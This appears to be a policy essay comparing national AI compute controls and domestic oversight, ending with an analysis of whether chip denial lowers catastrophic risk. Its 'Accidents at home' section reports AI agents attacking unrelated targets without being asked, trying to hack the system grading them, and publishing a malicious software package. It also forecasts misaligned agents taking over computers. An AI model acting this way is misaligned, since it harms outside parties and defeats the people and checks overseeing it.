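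China's export controls cover materials instead of chips. Since 2023 it has required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. In April 2025 it added seven rare-earth elements, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. That October it announced much wider rules, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review of rare-earth sales for use in advanced chips. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licence requirements.

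China also limits what its own companies buy. Its internet regulator told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop ordering an Nvidia graphics card made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. The import limits on the H200 followed the same policy. China was thus reducing its companies' supply of compute while the United States was loosening its own restrictions.

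### The four systems side by side

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight of frontier models | Voluntary federal review; binding laws in some states | Binding duties | Voluntary testing | Compulsory filing and assessment |
| What triggers it | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | Agreement with the developer | A public service that could influence opinion |
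| Main dangers covered | Cyberattacks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Political content, discrimination, privacy |
| Power to stop a release | No general power; export-control letter used in June 2026 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None specific to frontier models | Refusal of the filing |
| Main outward controls | Chips, chipmaking equipment, memory, some remote access | Common list with national licences, chiefly Dutch ones for ASML | Some chip technologies; investment reviews | Rare earths, gallium, germanium |
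| Limits on its own buyers | No comparable limits on AI chips | No comparable limits on AI chips | No comparable limits on AI chips | Guidance and import limits against Nvidia chips |

### Does the comparison show a choice?

One objection is that the absence of a European chip ban is weak evidence of European preferences, because only a country that dominates the supply of chips can choose to deny them to others. Neither the EU nor the UK could have stopped Nvidia from selling to China. If Nvidia were German, the EU might have written controls much like those of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

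The objection is right about finished AI chips but overstates the difference in power. The Netherlands has ASML, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, so both governments could withhold something that chipmakers elsewhere need. The Netherlands did so gradually and under pressure, while China used its controls largely as leverage in a trade dispute. This suggests that a strong position in the supply chain allows a government to restrict exports but does not determine its policy.

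The June directive also widened what the United States can deny. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes it as Washington's first effective use of a feared "kill switch" over AI models. A country needs leading developers to have such a switch, and apart from the United States perhaps only China has them.

Supplying chips does not affect a government's ability to regulate developers at home, so the objection does not apply to domestic AI oversight in the United States. If anything, the United States is better placed than the EU to impose obligations on developers, since most of the leading companies are within its jurisdiction and could not avoid its rules the way they could avoid EU rules, by leaving the market.

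A stronger objection to the European example is that the AI Act's heaviest duties fall mainly on American companies, just as American chip controls fall mainly on Chinese buyers. Regulating other countries' industries is easier than regulating one's own. In November 2023, when France and Germany had promising developers to protect, they and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models in place of binding rules. The Act passed with binding rules anyway, and they apply to the French developer Mistral if it trains a large enough model. But the EU has never had to decide whether to slow down a European company leading the field.

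China has faced something closer to that decision. It has leading developers and wants to catch up with the United States, yet it requires them to pass an assessment before they serve the public. It does this more for political control than to prevent catastrophic risk, so its rules are a poor model for safety policy. But they are evidence against the claim that compulsory checks before release are too great a burden for a country in a technological race. Trump made a similar claim when he cancelled the testing order in May.

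## Which rationale best explains the American record

Five rationales could explain American compute policy: national security, safety, commercial interest, legal convenience, and politics, including bargaining with China. Each would lead officials to restrict different targets at different times. Six episodes help compare them: the chip rules of 2022 and 2023, the 2023 reporting duty, its repeal, the H200 sales, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, and the chip bills of December 2026. National security best explains the main controls aimed abroad, but it does not explain the H200 sales or why officials restricted a model's users in every allied country.

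### What officials said they wanted

In his speech of 16 September 2022, Sullivan said the United States had tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies. He called this a "sliding scale" and rejected it for advanced logic and memory chips, saying the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), a think-tank commentary, the government had until then refused exports to China if they were likely to serve a military purpose or would make the United States lose its edge in a technology with military uses. Under the new aim, almost any advance in Chinese chips was a problem. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

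Sullivan also drew a lesson from the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls could keep technology from an enemy and also be "a new strategic asset" for wearing down its forces. He did not mention accidents or misuse involving American AI. Much of the speech was about industrial policy, including $52 billion for American chipmaking and research. The speech came two weeks after the first restrictions on Nvidia's AI chips became public, so Sullivan was partly explaining a policy that had already begun.

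BIS gave the purpose of its October 2022 rule as "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization". It listed nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and surveillance among its concerns. A year later, BIS added that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design of such weapons. It also said it had tried not to "undercut U.S. technology leadership or unduly interfere with commercial trade". Akin's *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2023) describes the new rules as aimed largely at "frontier" AI models in China.

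Executive Order 14110 followed less than two weeks later. Its title included the words "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) quoted when it proposed regular reporting. The order dealt with safety and BIS's chip rules with security, but officials soon combined the two. The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an intelligence assessment that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction". It also mentions offensive cyber operations. Both dangers appear in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. An amateur with a chemical weapon is dangerous regardless of America's lead over China, so the export rule rested partly on a safety argument. Unlike the order, the intelligence assessment, as BIS summarised it, did not mention models that evade human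 control.

The overlap had begun with the chip rules. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from CSET, the Georgetown research center where Feldgoise and Dohmen work, discusses two tasks for BIS: restricting China's access to rented chips and monitoring the development of large dual-use models on cloud services. The second task applies even when the developer is not Chinese.

These statements are weaker evidence of motive than they look, because the law limits the reasons an agency can give. BIS needed a national security or foreign policy reason to control exports, and a connection to defence to use the Defense Production Act. An official who worried mainly about loss of control over AI would have had to give much the same justifications. Officials' actions are more informative in cases where the rationales supported different policies.

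### Five explanations and what they predict

The security explanation assumes that Sullivan meant what he said. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes the 2022 controls as an attempt to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's development. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in a legal journal, treats them as part of a broad legal and economic strategy for competing with China. If this explanation is right, officials would have restricted chips in 2022 and closed loopholes in 2023. They might have accepted a reporting duty because it included questions about stolen models, then repealed most of it to help American developers move faster. They would have refused to sell the H200, aimed any restriction on Anthropic's models at rival countries, and welcomed the December bills.

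Some safety researchers see the chip controls as a possible first step toward a wider regime. Belfield, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, called them "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The term comes from nuclear weapons policy, where each additional country that can build a bomb adds to the danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) develops this idea and pairs international limits with regulation at home. However, it attributes chip-producing countries' participation in the current controls to "shared concern at Chinese capabilities and US alliance politics". Someone who supports chip controls on safety grounds can therefore accept that governments adopted them for another reason.

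If safety had been the main motive, the government would probably have combined the chip rules with duties for American developers, kept or replaced the reporting requirement, and been reluctant to equip more frontier developers with H200s. It would probably also have paused Fable 5 and any equally dangerous model for everyone in June 2026, and in December pursued domestic testing as well as chip controls.

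Advocates of the commercial explanation point to who gained. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that Washington never defined the "weaponization" of AI it wanted to prevent, that compute became the target because officials could count it, and that debate over the limits turned into bargaining over industrial advantage. CSIS argues more directly that the June 2026 order's long delay and softer terms reflect technology executives' "astonishing sway" over the executive branch.

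Almost any policy benefits some company, so the commercial explanation can be tested only if it specifies in advance whose interests officials were protecting. Chip controls, for example, hurt Nvidia but may help American AI developers. The version tested here is that officials tried to protect the American technology industry's sales and freedom to operate. It predicts no chip rules, no reporting duty, repeal of any existing duty, sales of the H200, no letter to Anthropic and no December bills.

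Legal convenience concerns the means officials chose. Export law gives them broad powers they can use quickly, while no statute clearly authorises the government to license AI models at home. Reddie, who called export controls a "blunt tool" for AI models, argued in an earlier paper with Gupta that export agencies were better suited to controlling compute than to judging the intentions of a model's user, because they already know how to write thresholds, license shipments and inspect facilities. Before he joined the White House, Ben Buchanan had also argued that the concentrated chip supply gave the United States leverage that control over data could not.

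This explanation predicts quick interim rules on chips, reporting requirements under an old defence statute, an easy repeal, changes to H200 policy by regulation, and an export-control letter when officials want to stop a domestic release. It makes no prediction about Congress, which can create new powers if it dislikes the existing ones.

The political explanation is that presidents may undo their opponents' policies and may use chips to obtain concessions from China. The first motive fits a reporting duty that a Democrat created and a Republican repealed. Under the second, the H200 would be leverage in negotiations, much as Commerce Secretary Lutnick had linked the H20 to rare-earth magnets. The June letter would stem from the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic. If the political explanation is right, we would also expect chip controls to change sharply with each new president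 and Republicans to resist bills that limit Trump's freedom to negotiate.

### How well the predictions fit

In this table, "yes" means an explanation predicts the main features of an episode, "partly" means it predicts some of them, and "no" means it predicts nearly the opposite.

| Episode | Security | Safety | Commercial interest | Legal convenience | Politics and bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
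| Chip rules, 2022 and 2023 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Reporting duty, 2023 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Repeal, 2025 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| H200 sales, from December 2025 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Chip bills, December 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | No prediction | Partly |

These ratings are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because a vague explanation is easier to rate "partly" than a precise one. Legal convenience gets that rating four times because it usually explains how officials acted but not why they wanted to. The commercial explanation makes definite predictions, and four of them are wrong.

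### The H200 and the return of the sliding scale

One way to defend the security explanation despite the H200 sales is to argue that the administration returned to the "sliding scale" policy Sullivan had abandoned, which aimed to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell and two behind Rubin, so selling it to China is consistent with that policy. BIS's stated aim in January 2026, that China's capabilities should not exceed America's, is also closer to the sliding scale than to the goal of the largest possible lead.

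But the old policy still required some way to keep technology from the Chinese military, and BIS had explained in 2022 why that was difficult. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian and defence research, which BIS said makes it "more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". BIS was explaining its limits on American help for Chinese chip factories, but the same problem applies to chips. Even so, the January 2026 rule relies on exporters and buyers to distinguish military users from civilian ones and show that the military users will not receive H200s.

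The other defence is that sales keep China dependent on American technology, an argument that predates the Trump administration's deals. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* records critics of the 2022 restrictions who warned that blocking Nvidia would give Chinese chip designers the customers they lacked. An official could sincerely support H200 sales for this reason and also want American companies to profit.

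The government's share of the revenue fits this argument badly. If the aim is to make Chinese developers dependent on American chips, the chips should be as cheap as possible compared with Huawei's. A 25 per cent charge either raises their price or reduces Nvidia's incentive to sell them. The charge makes more sense if officials wanted to raise money or show voters that the country was getting something in return.

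Gupta and Reddie attribute the H200 decision to a missing definition. Without one, they write, security became "a label attached to whatever threshold was convenient". They add that the limits miss many real weapons. Ukraine uses small AI models on hardware about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200, and a dataset of Chinese origin trains models to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie argue that if officials cared about weapons, they should have tested what AI systems can do.

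This is a good criticism of the policy but weaker evidence about its motive, since officials can choose a poor instrument in good faith. The 2022 rule also named uses that do need a lot of computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. A better definition would probably not have stopped the H200 sales either, because the administration could still have changed the licensing policy. The paper appeared in January 2026, before congressional leaders agreed to add a Blackwell ban to the defence bill. That agreement shows bargaining over thresholds does not always favour the chip industry.

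A narrower commercial explanation is the officials' personal financial interest. *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga* (Lincicome, 2026) summarises reports that Lutnick's family and former investment firm held large investments in Nvidia and in Southeast Asian data centres that use its chips. Lutnick had backed the exports against the views of other Trump officials. Trump bought Nvidia shares a week before the administration loosened the H200 rules, and his holding may have exceeded $60 million by the end of August 2026.

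Lincicome writes that "whether these dots connect remains to be seen", and the timing alone does not show that they do. Trump had wanted a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue since the previous summer, so the decision can be explained without a private motive. Lincicome, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, is more interested in the general problem that conflicts of interest are inevitable when the government participates in a market it regulates. A 25 per cent share of sales is a clear example because it gives the government itself a financial reason to approve them.

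### A domestic restraint in the form of an export control

The June letter restricted an American company because foreigners might misuse its product. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) emphasises the effect on other countries and treats the letter as evidence that the United States has the legal power and political will to decide which countries may use frontier AI. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or a contractual remedy.

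Foreign access was probably not the government's main concern, because Lutnick turned to nationality only after officials failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release for everyone. He also withdrew the letter once Anthropic improved its safeguards. If the aim had been to keep the model from rivals permanently, better safeguards alone would not have been enough, because a rival might still have found a way around them.

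The letter was also stricter in one respect than the rules on advanced chips. In 2022 BIS exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirement for chips and related technology bound for China, so a Chinese engineer in California did not need a licence under that requirement to see the controlled technology. The 2026 letter applied even to a British engineer at Anthropic's office. A policy directed at rivals would hardly treat allies' citizens more strictly than BIS had treated Chinese citizens four years earlier.

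BIS's use of the law is easier to explain, because in both 2022 and 2026 officials found a route that let them act immediately. In 2022 the agency chose not to use the statute on emerging technologies for its chipmaking controls because it considered the matter too urgent for the comment period that route included. In 2026 Lutnick's letter relied on the same statute's power to impose interim controls.

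The safety explanation fits this case fairly well, since the reported danger came from a flaw in the model's safeguards and the restriction ended after Anthropic addressed it. But a consistent safety policy would have applied the same test to every developer. Officials did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, yet GPT-5.5 had remained on sale throughout, and Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 could reproduce the same results.

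Politics may explain why Anthropic alone received a letter. Klare traces part of the administration's more cautious approach to a dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which largely barred it from federal contracts. Officials may have been quicker to punish a company they already distrusted. But OpenAI's willingness to limit its own release explains the difference equally well, because it left the government with nothing to order.

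### The repeal and the change of course

The repeal looks like ordinary party politics, because Trump cancelled dozens of other Biden policies at the same time. It also fits the commercial explanation, since it removed an obligation from American developers.

Security is a weaker explanation for Trump's decision to drop all the questions. He could have kept those about the theft of model weights, which matter to anyone who wants to keep American technology from China. According to Klare, the administration at the time saw a race that the United States would win by leaving companies alone. That is a security argument for deregulation, but it does not explain why officials would want to know less about possible theft.

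Public opinion is a poor explanation for the light domestic rules. CSIS reports that Americans "overwhelmingly" want the federal government to regulate AI, even if this slows innovation. An administration seeking votes would have promised more oversight before the midterm elections. If politics explains the repeal, the causes were hostility to Biden's policies and the influence of donors and executives.

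Party loyalty alone cannot explain why the same president introduced a federal review sixteen months later. The main change in that time was in what AI models could do. Klare mentions models that got around their guardrails and Mythos's ability to find software flaws. This supports both the safety and security explanations, since officials responded to a new danger even though they had to partly reverse themselves. But they kept the review voluntary, and the White House chief of staff has a formal role in designating the models it covers. CSIS takes her role as a sign that political judgement may outweigh technical expertise.

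### Congress and the Nvidia scandal

The chip bills are the best recent evidence for the security explanation. Members of both parties supported limits that would cost American chipmakers sales and reduce the president's freedom to make deals with China.

The scandal over Jensen Huang also influenced policy. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule on remote access the first policy response to it. *Nvidia Case Is a Test for Congress* (Waldman, 2026) reports that Republican Senator John Kennedy said the Commerce Department appeared to have let the Chinese Communist Party get around the chip controls.

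The scandal explains the timing of the bills better than their purpose, because support for them had been growing for months before Huang resigned. Politics probably turned existing concern about China into a measure that leaders could no longer postpone.

The White House was moving in a different direction. Waldman writes that Trump called in to a meeting of Nvidia's board on 23 November and pressed it to bring Huang back, which it did. Ten days later, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain with Congress. An explanation that fits Congress's actions may therefore not fit the president's, even in the same month.

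### From policy to motive

The American record comes from at least three sets of decision-makers, so it is misleading to ask what "the United States" wanted. Each is more consistent on its own. The Biden administration pursued security abroad and added a modest safety measure at home. The Trump White House has been more willing to trade away chip restrictions for money or diplomatic advantage, and it opposed binding domestic rules until a particular model alarmed it. Congress has supported restrictions on China fairly steadily but has not agreed on rules for American developers.

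Even within these groups, people have different aims. Lutnick disagreed with colleagues over chip exports, and the agencies competed for control of model testing. Members of a coalition can also support the same measure for different reasons, as Senator Warren and the Republican sponsors of the chip bills do, and the text of the bills cannot show which motive mattered more.

The absence of a policy is especially hard to interpret. Congress may have failed to pass a domestic oversight law because members consider it unnecessary, but disputes over details and state laws could have produced the same result even if every member were worried about safety.

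The test is also limited because it covers only six episodes, and they are not independent. The repeal depended on the earlier reporting duty, and the scandal over Nvidia grew out of earlier chip sales. The predictions come from people who already know what happened. A supporter of any explanation could adjust it to fit one more episode, as supporters of the security explanation can by pointing to the return of the sliding scale.

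Choices that require officials to give something up would be better evidence of their motives. If Trump vetoed the defence bill over the Blackwell ban, that would strongly suggest he values the freedom to sell chips. Signing it would reveal much less, because he might accept a ban he dislikes to get the military funding. Internal records of the H200 decision and the June letter could show which arguments persuaded officials. Lutnick was involved in both, and senators could ask him about them at this month's hearing.

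## Whether chip denial with light domestic rules can reduce catastrophic risk

Keeping chips from China while placing few binding federal duties on American developers could lower or raise the risk of a catastrophe, even if safety was not the policy's main motive.

Whether chip denial with light domestic rules can reduce catastrophic risk depends partly on the type of catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or a comparable harm, a far higher threshold than the 50 deaths or injuries in the Great American AI Act draft. The possible causes it discusses include a government that uses AI to dominate others, a war to stop a rival from developing AI first, and misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Chip denial could reduce the first danger if the government is China's,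 but its effect on the other two is much less certain.

### What denial could achieve

Dario Amodei of Anthropic first argued for chip denial on military grounds. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that both the United States and China would have such systems if China could get that many chips, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. He thought China could not smuggle in enough chips, because smugglers could hide a $1 billion trade but not a $100 billion one.

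A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called denying China chips and chipmaking tools perhaps the most important single action available. He feared that the Chinese government would use AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons. Using AI on that scale takes a lot of chips, so denying it chips could limit the harm even if China had an excellent model. This is probably the best safety argument for the controls, because it doesn't depend on how American developers behave.

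The argument is weaker for terrorists and criminals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from such "rogue actors" a main aim. But a small group needs only a few dozen chips to run a model, and it can download many Chinese models for free.

Chip denial might also limit the number of developers near the frontier. Each additional developer could release a dangerous model or lose control of one, and a few companies can agree on precautions more easily than many. Brookings reports that a shortage of compute, caused by export controls and limited capital, holds back Chinese developers, especially start-ups. However, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. Not all of these Chinese companies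 are close to the frontier, but the controls have clearly not reduced Chinese AI to one or two companies.

Finally, chips could give the United States bargaining power. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that democracies share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the group's standards, so a government that wanted chips would have a reason to accept safety rules. Washington did not use this leverage in the H200 sales, because it did not ask Chinese developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

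### An illustration of what a lead is worth

The remaining argument for denial concerns time. A country that is ahead can slow down for a while and still be first. Suppose that American developers are L months ahead of Chinese ones and spend a share s of that lead on safety work they would otherwise have skipped:

time gained for safety = s × L

The numbers in this table only illustrate the formula and are not estimates:

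| American lead (L) | Months gained if s = 0 | Months gained if s = 0.1 | Months gained if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 12 months | 0 | 1.2 | 6 |

Chip denial lengthens the lead, while domestic rules or strong industry norms raise the share of it that developers spend on safety. Doubling a 6-month lead adds 3 months of safety work if developers spend half the lead on safety, but adds nothing if they spend none of it. When the share is small, raising it usually helps more than lengthening the lead. For example, with a 6-month lead and a share of one tenth, doubling the lead adds about 18 days of safety work, while raising the share to one half adds 2.4 months.

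The formula treats American developers as a single company, which makes their lead over China look more useful than it is. A leading American developer worries about its nearest competitor, which is usually another American developer. If it is three weeks ahead of that competitor, it would lose first place by delaying any longer than that, even if China is a year behind. A rule that slowed all American developers equally would let them use the national lead without losing ground to one another.

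Domestic rules on model security can also protect America's lead, because a Chinese developer that stole a US model's weights would catch up at once, however few chips it had bought.

The formula also treats every month as equally useful, but safety researchers learn more from some models than from others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, developers should save their lead for a slowdown when models are both dangerous and informative, which he thinks they now are, but they can do so only if the lead lasts until then.

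### The American lead in late 2026

Numerical estimates of how far Chinese AI models lag range from about four to nine months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of about four months for models that anyone can download. Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be about nine months, and linked it to export controls, China's still-developing chips and a crackdown on distillation. Brookings puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind.

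Other estimates compare test scores. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, though its publisher, China Daily, is owned by the Chinese state. These percentages do not convert neatly into months. They also depend on which tests the analysts choose, and public comparisons can miss models that companies have not released.

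America's lead over China in models does not seem to have grown since early 2025, when Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. Its lead in computing power may have grown, however. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best chips were falling further behind America's, in significant part because of export controls.

This does not prove that the controls failed, because without them China might have caught up completely. Chinese developers also obtained some American computing power through licensed sales, smuggling and rentals abroad. Amodei calls the controls a major contributor to the American lead, which is plausible, though his company has a commercial interest in them. Nobody has shown how many months of the lead come from chip denial, so the effect of tighter controls on L is uncertain.

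Whatever its cause, the American lead looks too short to reduce catastrophic risk by much. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Even a nine-month lead spent entirely on safety would fall short of that. If Americans spent half their lead on safety, they would need a lead of two to four years to get the same one or two years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows.

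### Whether developers have slowed down

In September 2026 several leading executives, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, said that AI development needed to slow. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, covers their statements and lists obstacles to a slowdown, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump.

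In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster, and an incident at OpenAI had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted companies to agree to limit how fast they develop AI, but warned that some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support.

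*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November the company took the more costly step of postponing the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better, and said no particular incident had prompted the delay. It also moved more than 100 technical employees away from making models more capable. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

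Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, or 15 per cent of a nine-month lead. If every leading American developer delayed training by six weeks, s would be well above zero. But a delay at one company does not slow the whole American frontier, because its competitors can continue. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but a company can do that without postponing a training run.

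OpenAI's record is mixed. Basu reports that in September Altman postponed the company's stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same day, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, and The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

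The White House has not tried to require by law that more of the lead go to safety. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump rejected calls to slow down and favoured minimal regulation to keep the United States dominant. The voluntary September accord sets no limit on speed. For now, a few competing companies decide how much of the lead goes to safety.

### Accidents at home

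In 2026, American models reached systems outside their test environments more than once. The incident that alarmed Amodei involved a large group of OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Gangwar adds that Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public library of Python software.

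The OpenAI incident hurt no one and caused little economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from a competitor of OpenAI, but he also acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at his own company.

Export controls could not have prevented any of these incidents, because the developers were American companies that could legally buy the chips. A longer American lead would not make such incidents less likely either. The most capable systems would come for longer from a country with few binding federal duties for developers, although European and state rules fill part of the gap.

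The federal review is also poorly suited to this danger because it takes place shortly before a limited release, and a model can cause harm well before then, during the developer's own tests. The review's tests of cyber capability show whether a model can break into a system, but not necessarily whether it will do so without being asked.

The incidents are strong evidence that a serious failure could begin in an American company with no hostile government involved. They do not show that American models are more dangerous than Chinese ones, since outsiders know about them largely through the companies' own disclosures, and Chinese developers may have had similar accidents that they did not disclose. If Chinese developers are less careful, denying them chips could prevent some of their accidents.

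Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of chip denial, wants much stricter domestic rules to go with it. In his June essay, he proposes that models above a compute threshold be tested by an independent evaluator for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The tests would be compulsory, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He also asks for tighter chip controls in the same essay. In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the law should limit how fast AI can improve itself.

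### How China might respond

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a country as "racing" if it acts mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others. By AGI they mean AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. A racing country has two priorities: avoiding rules that would slow its own developers, and slowing its competitors. American policy since 2025 has often followed both, though the H200 sales did not follow the second.

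The authors present the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does.

The scores leave out the danger that racing creates for the country that does it. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that this danger lowers a racing country's score by 1.5 points. Against a country that holds back, racing would then score 2.5 points and holding back would score 3, so holding back would be better. Racing would still be better against a country that is also racing, since it would score 0.5 points and holding back would score nothing. Each country's best choice would then depend on what it expects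 the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is certain to, and argue that a country can influence its opponent's choice.

Chip denial could lead American developers to use a smaller share of their lead for safety. If the Chinese government saw it as preparation for American domination, it might put more money into AI and take more risks, and American developers might then feel less able to slow down. If their lead doubled from 6 months to 12 but they cut the share used for safety from one half to one fifth, their time for safety would fall from 3 months to 2.4. Doubling the lead adds time for safety only if the share falls by less than half.

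A very large lead could itself also be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, with methods ranging from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If they are right, the threat might discourage a reckless project, but a country whose lead kept growing could become a target before it had used its extra time. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to provide one.

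If the United States and China agreed to slow down together, the time gained could be longer than the American lead. Amodei thinks even a modest slowdown of AI that improves itself would greatly increase safety with little strategic disadvantage, and he compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. He admits that it would be hard to get China to agree and to verify that it complied.

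Safety advocates disagree about whether to deny chips while seeking such an agreement. Amodei wants to keep the export controls during talks, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Lifland would first pause American AI research and development, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would try to slow China down only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks that Amodei's adversarial description of China makes a good outcome less likely.

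Amodei's approach makes more sense if a chip shortage would make Chinese leaders more willing to negotiate, while Lifland's makes more sense if it would convince them that they must race. The planned hotline suggests that the two governments can cooperate on small matters while the controls remain in place. A joint slowdown would require much more from both, including domestic limits that the United States has so far declined to impose on its developers.
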